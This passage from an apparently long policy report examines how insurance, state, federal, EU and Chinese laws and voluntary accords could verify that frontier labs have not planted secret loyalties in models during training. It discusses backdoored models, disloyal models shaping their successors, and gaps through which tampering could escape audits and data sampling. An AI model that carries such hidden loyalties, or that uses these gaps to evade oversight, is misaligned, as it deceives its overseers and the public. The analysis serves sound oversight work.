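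Policies commonly exclude deliberate acts by the policyholder. In California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, the insurance code bars insurers from paying for losses caused by the policyholder's wilful act. A court would probably treat a chief executive's order as the lab's own act, but might not treat an engineer's act against the lab's wishes the same way. Insurance is therefore much better suited to covering losses from tampering by a rogue engineer or an intruder than from tampering by the people in charge.

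This exclusion weakens the case for insurers as verifiers, because an insurer that will never pay for an executive's sabotage has little reason to look for it in advance. The insurer does have a strong reason to investigate after a loss, since proof that an executive gave the order could let it refuse the claim, but by then the loyal model has already done the damage.

Under ordinary liability cover, too, an insurer's incentive to look for tampering depends on timing. Before the first policy begins, the insurer wants to find any existing tampering so that it can decline the risk. Once it has sold the policy, exposing an undetected loyalty in the model could trigger claims on it. The most thorough search should therefore come before cover starts, and the inspector should have a duty to report tampering to someone besides the insurer and the lab.

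A lab may also insure itself. It can set aside money for losses or buy a policy from a captive, an insurance company the lab owns. A captive's inspectors would ultimately answer to the same executives as the lab's internal auditors.

### Compulsory cover and a public backstop

Trout accepts that the market is unlikely to solve these problems alone and proposes a narrow legal mandate. Frontier developers would have to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and could not use pure captives, which insure only their owner. The mandate would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Each lab would then have money at stake in the others' safety, and none could shop around for a less demanding inspector.

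For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums that reflect the risk. Nuclear power is again a precedent, since insurers and plant operators would not go ahead without government support. The premiums would make a lab pay for the danger it now imposes on others, even if no payout could repair the damage.

This addresses the problems of captives and limited capital well, but it doesn't deal with deliberate acts. A mandate could require the insurer to compensate victims even when an executive was responsible, which would give it a reason to look for executive tampering. But the labs would own a mutual, so their executives might influence its inspectors. And if one insurer's method had a blind spot, every lab would share it. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

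A sceptic might also ask why a government that can require labs to buy insurance shouldn't just require inspections. Trout answers that insurers already know how to assess risks and can adjust their prices and requirements as evidence improves, which suits a fast-changing technology. That advantage is weakest for secret loyalties, because insurers have so little evidence to learn from. Direct inspection by an independent body looks like the better tool against a lab's own leaders, with insurance as a supplement.

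Trout's view of the financial case has also shifted. In the 2024 paper, Trout argued that developers were partly "judgment-proof", or too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, so liability alone would not make them careful enough. In the 2025 paper, Trout found little evidence of this among the major developers and put more weight on the race for market share and on overconfident founders. If that is right, a large lab already has a lot to lose even without insurance, and an insurer would contribute mainly by inspecting it.

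### What an insurer could check now

An insurer could begin by covering losses that have a known ceiling and result from tampering by rogue employees or intruders. For example, a policy might pay to investigate a corrupted training run and repeat it from the last clean checkpoint. The insurer could roughly estimate the cost from the lab's computing records. Such a policy would also give the lab a reason to look for tampering, because the lab would be paid when it found some, whereas liability cover pays only after others have been harmed.

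In return, the insurer could require a Type 2 SOC 2 report that covers training. Few insurers are likely to have staff who can judge what a dataset teaches a model, so the insurer would probably hire a specialist to test the lab's approvals, logs and checkpoints. The insurer could also keep the outside copy of the log fingerprints, since it would want reliable records if it had to settle a claim.

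Companies that build products on the lab's models also have insurers, who could ask which model each product uses and whether anyone outside the lab has checked how that model was trained. A frontier lab is unlikely to answer one software company, but it would find it harder to ignore hundreds of customers who needed the answer to renew their cover.

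## What laws and voluntary commitments require

A legislature can order a lab to open its training records, which insurers and customers can only request. As of December 2026, no enacted law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China required an attestation of training-process integrity.

An Illinois law comes closest to requiring outside audits of how AI models are trained. From 2028 it will require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers, but the auditors will check compliance with state safety rules that barely mention training. The table compares laws, bills and pledges on four questions. It includes bills that never became law because they show the strictest requirements lawmakers have been willing to support.

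| Instrument | Status | Must an outsider check? | Does the check cover how the lab trained the model? | Must the outsider give an opinion? | Is there a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, yearly | Only the lab's safety and security measures | Yes, on compliance | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
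| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York, S. 10373 | Bill introduced in May 2026 | Yes, yearly | Only what the lab's own framework promises | Yes, on compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yes, yearly | Only the security of unreleased weights, and what the lab's framework promises | Yes, on compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
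| Michigan, House Bill 4668 | Bill introduced in June 2025 | Yes, yearly | Only what the lab's own protocol promises | Yes, on compliance | Yes |
| US Senate, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025 | Yes, a federal programme | Possibly, since officials could demand code and training data | No, though officials would report test results | At least $1 million a day |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | No, testing is voluntary | No | No | No |
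| EU AI Act | In force | Only if the Commission decides to | Possibly | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, with exceptions | No, evaluators test the model | No | Only through the AI Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes | Partly, through controls that operate during training | Undefined | No |

### The audit that Illinois will require

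Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make AI developers hire an independent auditor. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The yearly audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

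The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company it covers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. An auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. This process includes most elements of an attestation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works.

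The audit may still reveal little about training. The framework has to cover ten subjects, and the most relevant one is how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. Every training run modifies weights, so an auditor could argue that this covers a run with a secret dataset. A lab could reply that the clause concerns access to files. The clause also may not apply if a chief executive gets the dataset approved under the company's own rules, because the change is then arguably authorised.

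The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
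- evaded the control of its developer or user

A model that slightly favours an executive's friends when officials choose suppliers would not fit this definition. A model that helped the executive seize power might fit it, but a lawyer could argue that the model never evaded its developer's control, because it was following instructions from the person who runs the developer. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

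A company that discovers tampering with a model may not have to report it. It must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but an unauthorised change to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If staff found a loyalty planted in the model before it hurt anyone, it would have to qualify on other grounds, for example because the model had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

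A lab could voluntarily close much of this gap by writing its declared training process into its framework, because the law requires a company to comply with its own framework. If a lab committed there to two approvals for every post-training dataset, the auditor would have to check for them, and the state could fine the lab for skipping one. But each added commitment also adds a risk of being fined, so the law gives labs a reason to keep their frameworks general.

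### What the Illinois auditor may see and say

The auditor has a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. This right is stronger than the access auditors get under the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the labs decide how much to show. However, the Illinois General Assembly did not list training data, code or run records, so a lab and its auditor could disagree about whether the work requires them. The company may also require auditors to read material on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove it.

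The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are no agreed standards for AI training yet, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials may also ask to see the report, but the Act lets the company make the same kinds of redaction for them, so they might be unable to check whether a redaction hid something important.

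The Act's whistleblower rules would help more against a hostile leader. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report problems. The developers must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but need not share an accusation with the officer or director it names. The rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whom the chief executive had told to add dataset D might not be covered, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

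The Act's maximum fines are small for companies of this size, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.002% of that revenue. A published report of serious failings would probably cost the lab more in lost customers. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who certifies a false report, though general fraud laws might apply.

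The audit duty may also change before it begins. As Levi and colleagues note, Illinois passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and Congress has already tried to override state AI laws. The Act lets a company comply with future federal rules instead, provided that those rules require audits at least as strict.

### Audits that California and New York dropped

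California nearly became the first jurisdiction to require audits with SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with duties that began before training, including cybersecurity protections and a written safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because he thought it singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

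Its successor, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The July draft included annual third-party audits, inspired by a state working group's recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis published that month. The final law left them out. Large developers must publish a framework and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

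SB 53 punishes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab claimed that nobody could secretly change its weights, knowing this was false, California could fine it up to $1 million. But the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the claim is true. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* describes an older state duty to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI. This documentation is a limited public account of one part of training, and no auditor has to confirm it.

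In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. These laws may make good auditors easier to find, but neither requires a lab to have its training audited. A California State Senate analysis of a 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one required by another state law, so under that definition the audit requirement has to come from elsewhere.

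New York also removed an audit requirement from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to a law firm's account published by Mondaq. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text, and the final version does not require a third-party audit (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

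The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework covering the same ten subjects as Illinois's, including how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but state officials would have to learn of the breach from an incident report, a member of the public or their own enquiries.

In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed bringing outside checks back. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would improve on the Illinois audit in several ways:

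- The verifier would report where a framework is too vague to test.
- The verifier would judge whether the lab's redactions were justified, and whether its public statements conflicted with the findings.
- State officials could read the full report without redactions.
- The verifier, and not the lab, would publish the summary.
- From 2029, labs could use only verifiers that the state had accredited.
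- Regulators would set the minimum access a lab has to give.

The rule on vague frameworks matters most for training. If a lab's framework said only "we protect our weights from insiders", almost any practice would comply, and under this bill the verifier would have to point that out. The verifier would still measure each lab against its own framework, however, and could not require the framework to cover datasets or graders. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would similarly require yearly audits of whether a large developer has followed its own safety protocol.

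### What US federal officials could demand

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed much deeper access than any of these states. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights, and detailed information about how it trained the model. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

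With this material, an examiner could compare the training data with the lab's description of it and search for examples that favour a particular person. But the bill's programme would test for dangers such as loss of control and misuse by hostile actors, and officials wouldn't have to say whether the lab had followed a declared process. The bill's list of materials also doesn't expressly include approval records or computing cluster logs, though officials might obtain them as information about training. Without them, an examiner would struggle to tell whether the lab had handed over all its data.

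The bill would also concentrate the checking in one federal department, which would offer little protection against a disloyal head of government. Congress has not passed it.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 takes a voluntary approach. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* describes a two-stage process. Agencies first develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before a wider release.

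This tests what a finished model can do, and the order does not call for training records. The order also rules out the kind of power a compulsory check would need. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The government also kept the resulting testing framework secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only participating companies would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Hiding the questions in a test of cyberattacks is reasonable, since a lab could otherwise train its model to pass. But if the criteria are secret too, customers can't know what it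 means that a model was tested.

Officials can also use export controls to put pressure on a lab. According to Forlini, in June 2026 the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available. A government that can stop a release can ask for training records, among many other things, in return for allowing it. But export controls regulate who may receive a model and give the public no assurance about how the lab made it.

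### Inspection powers in Europe, China and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a compulsory declared process. Anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must write technical documentation of how they trained and tested it, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation has to cover:

- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them
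- what the model is designed to optimise
- where the data came from, and how the provider selected and filtered them
- the number of data points and their main characteristics
- the computing power and time that training took

An examiner could use much of this. If the lab's documents describe three post-training datasets and the run used four, the documents are wrong. But the list does not include file fingerprints, the names of people who approved each change, abandoned runs or the rule for choosing which checkpoint to release. A provider could describe its data accurately in general terms and leave out 3,000 examples without an ordinary reader noticing.

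No outsider has to confirm the documents, but the European Commission can demand them, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

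These inspection powers can be stronger than an audit when officials already suspect a problem. But officials must choose to use them, so a model can stay on the market for years without anyone outside the lab comparing its documents with its training logs. A yearly audit happens whether or not anyone has raised a concern.

The potential fines are much larger than in Illinois. A provider that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

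The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor must give a positive or negative opinion on whether they complied. Cooley compares the Illinois audit with this one. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent requirement for training.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds detail to the AI Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, so breaking the Code could contribute to a case under the Act.

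For the most capable models, signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators examine what the model does, and the Code does not require them to trace each dataset to its approval.

The Code's section on insider threats is more relevant. Companies agree to run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, and to check training data for signs of tampering. The data check addresses the danger directly, but the companies carry it out themselves.

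EU duties also depend on a model reaching the market. A model that a lab uses only internally may fall outside them, even though it could pass a loyalty on to the next model the lab sells. The state laws in Illinois, New York and California go a little further, because the frameworks they require must cover catastrophic risks from a lab's internal use of its models.

China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services require a provider under inspection to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and make sure that at least 96% are acceptable. The standard mainly targets content that Chinese authorities forbid. It would be a poor test for tampering, because a dataset could pass with 160 bad examples in a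 sample of 4,000.

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but Levi and colleagues point out that labs take part voluntarily.

### The White House accord

After a run of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

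1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The design resembles Sarbanes-Oxley in that managers run the controls, others test them, and a board committee oversees both. It is the only American measure now in effect that calls for an outside check on controls that operate during training. If a lab decided that those controls include dataset approvals, signed checkpoints and protected logs, the outside auditor would test much of what a training audit requires.

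The accord doesn't require that choice. Its first layer covers monitoring a model's behavior and capabilities, especially those related to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and entering systems it shouldn't. A lab could meet this requirement by testing checkpoints during a run, without recording who added which data. Such tests might miss a secret loyalty for the same reasons tests of the finished model do.

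On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

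A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor because, as Stan notes, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor needs criteria to test against, but the minimum standards aren't due until a month after the auditor is hired. These are internal standards that each company may write for itself, so a lab with demanding standards could receive a worse report than one that had promised very little.

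According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". Monitoring is ongoing and need not end in an audit opinion. The accord also does not specify what records the auditor may see, how much evidence is enough, or who counts as qualified or independent. Assessment firms already disagree about who qualifies and who is independent. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers gives the public a right to read them.

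Nobody can enforce the accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. A company could withdraw from the accord without breaking any law, though it might face a case for deceiving its customers if it publicly claimed to have hired an auditor when it hadn't.

It could still have practical effects before any of the statutes do. The companies should have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and what those auditors do in 2027 may become the "best practices" that Illinois tells its auditors to follow. Later auditors will find it easier to ask for dataset approvals and training logs if the first auditors do so. If the first auditors only review test results, labs may argue that this is the accepted standard.

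### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

The signatories disagreed about what should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

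In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined the law he wanted for frontier labs. It would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his law would make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

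The embedded evaluators matter most for training-process integrity. Anthropic can currently end METR's access at any time, and a law could take that power away. An evaluator with a legal right to stay could keep asking about a dataset after the chief executive had told them to stop. But evaluators could still spend all their time on other risks unless the law also required the lab to declare its training process and the evaluators to give an opinion on whether the lab had followed it.

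The waiting period could also help, although Amodei proposes it to slow AI development. In Forethought's scenario, each disloyal model helps build the next. A gap of two or three months would give auditors time to trace a new model's data and replay parts of its post-training before the model could influence its successor.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to restrain. Large firms can pay for lawyers and evaluators and withstand delays better than smaller rivals can, so they may welcome rules that keep those rivals out. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic is a leading lab whose staff know more than most legislators about what the rules should say.

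The objection is strongest against the power to block training, because whoever held that power would decide which companies could compete, and established labs would have a strong reason to influence the decision. It is weaker against an audit of how a lab trained its model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit starts at about $1 million, a small expense for a company that can pay for frontier training. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as Illinois did with its $500 million revenue threshold.

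Capture could still happen if the leading labs wrote the criteria. They could define the declared process to suit their own record-keeping and leave out whatever they preferred not to show. They could also favour auditors who already depended on them. Sacks's worry is therefore a good reason to have someone else write the criteria and choose the auditors, but a much weaker reason to leave the checking to the labs, because a lab that checks itself has even more control over the rules.
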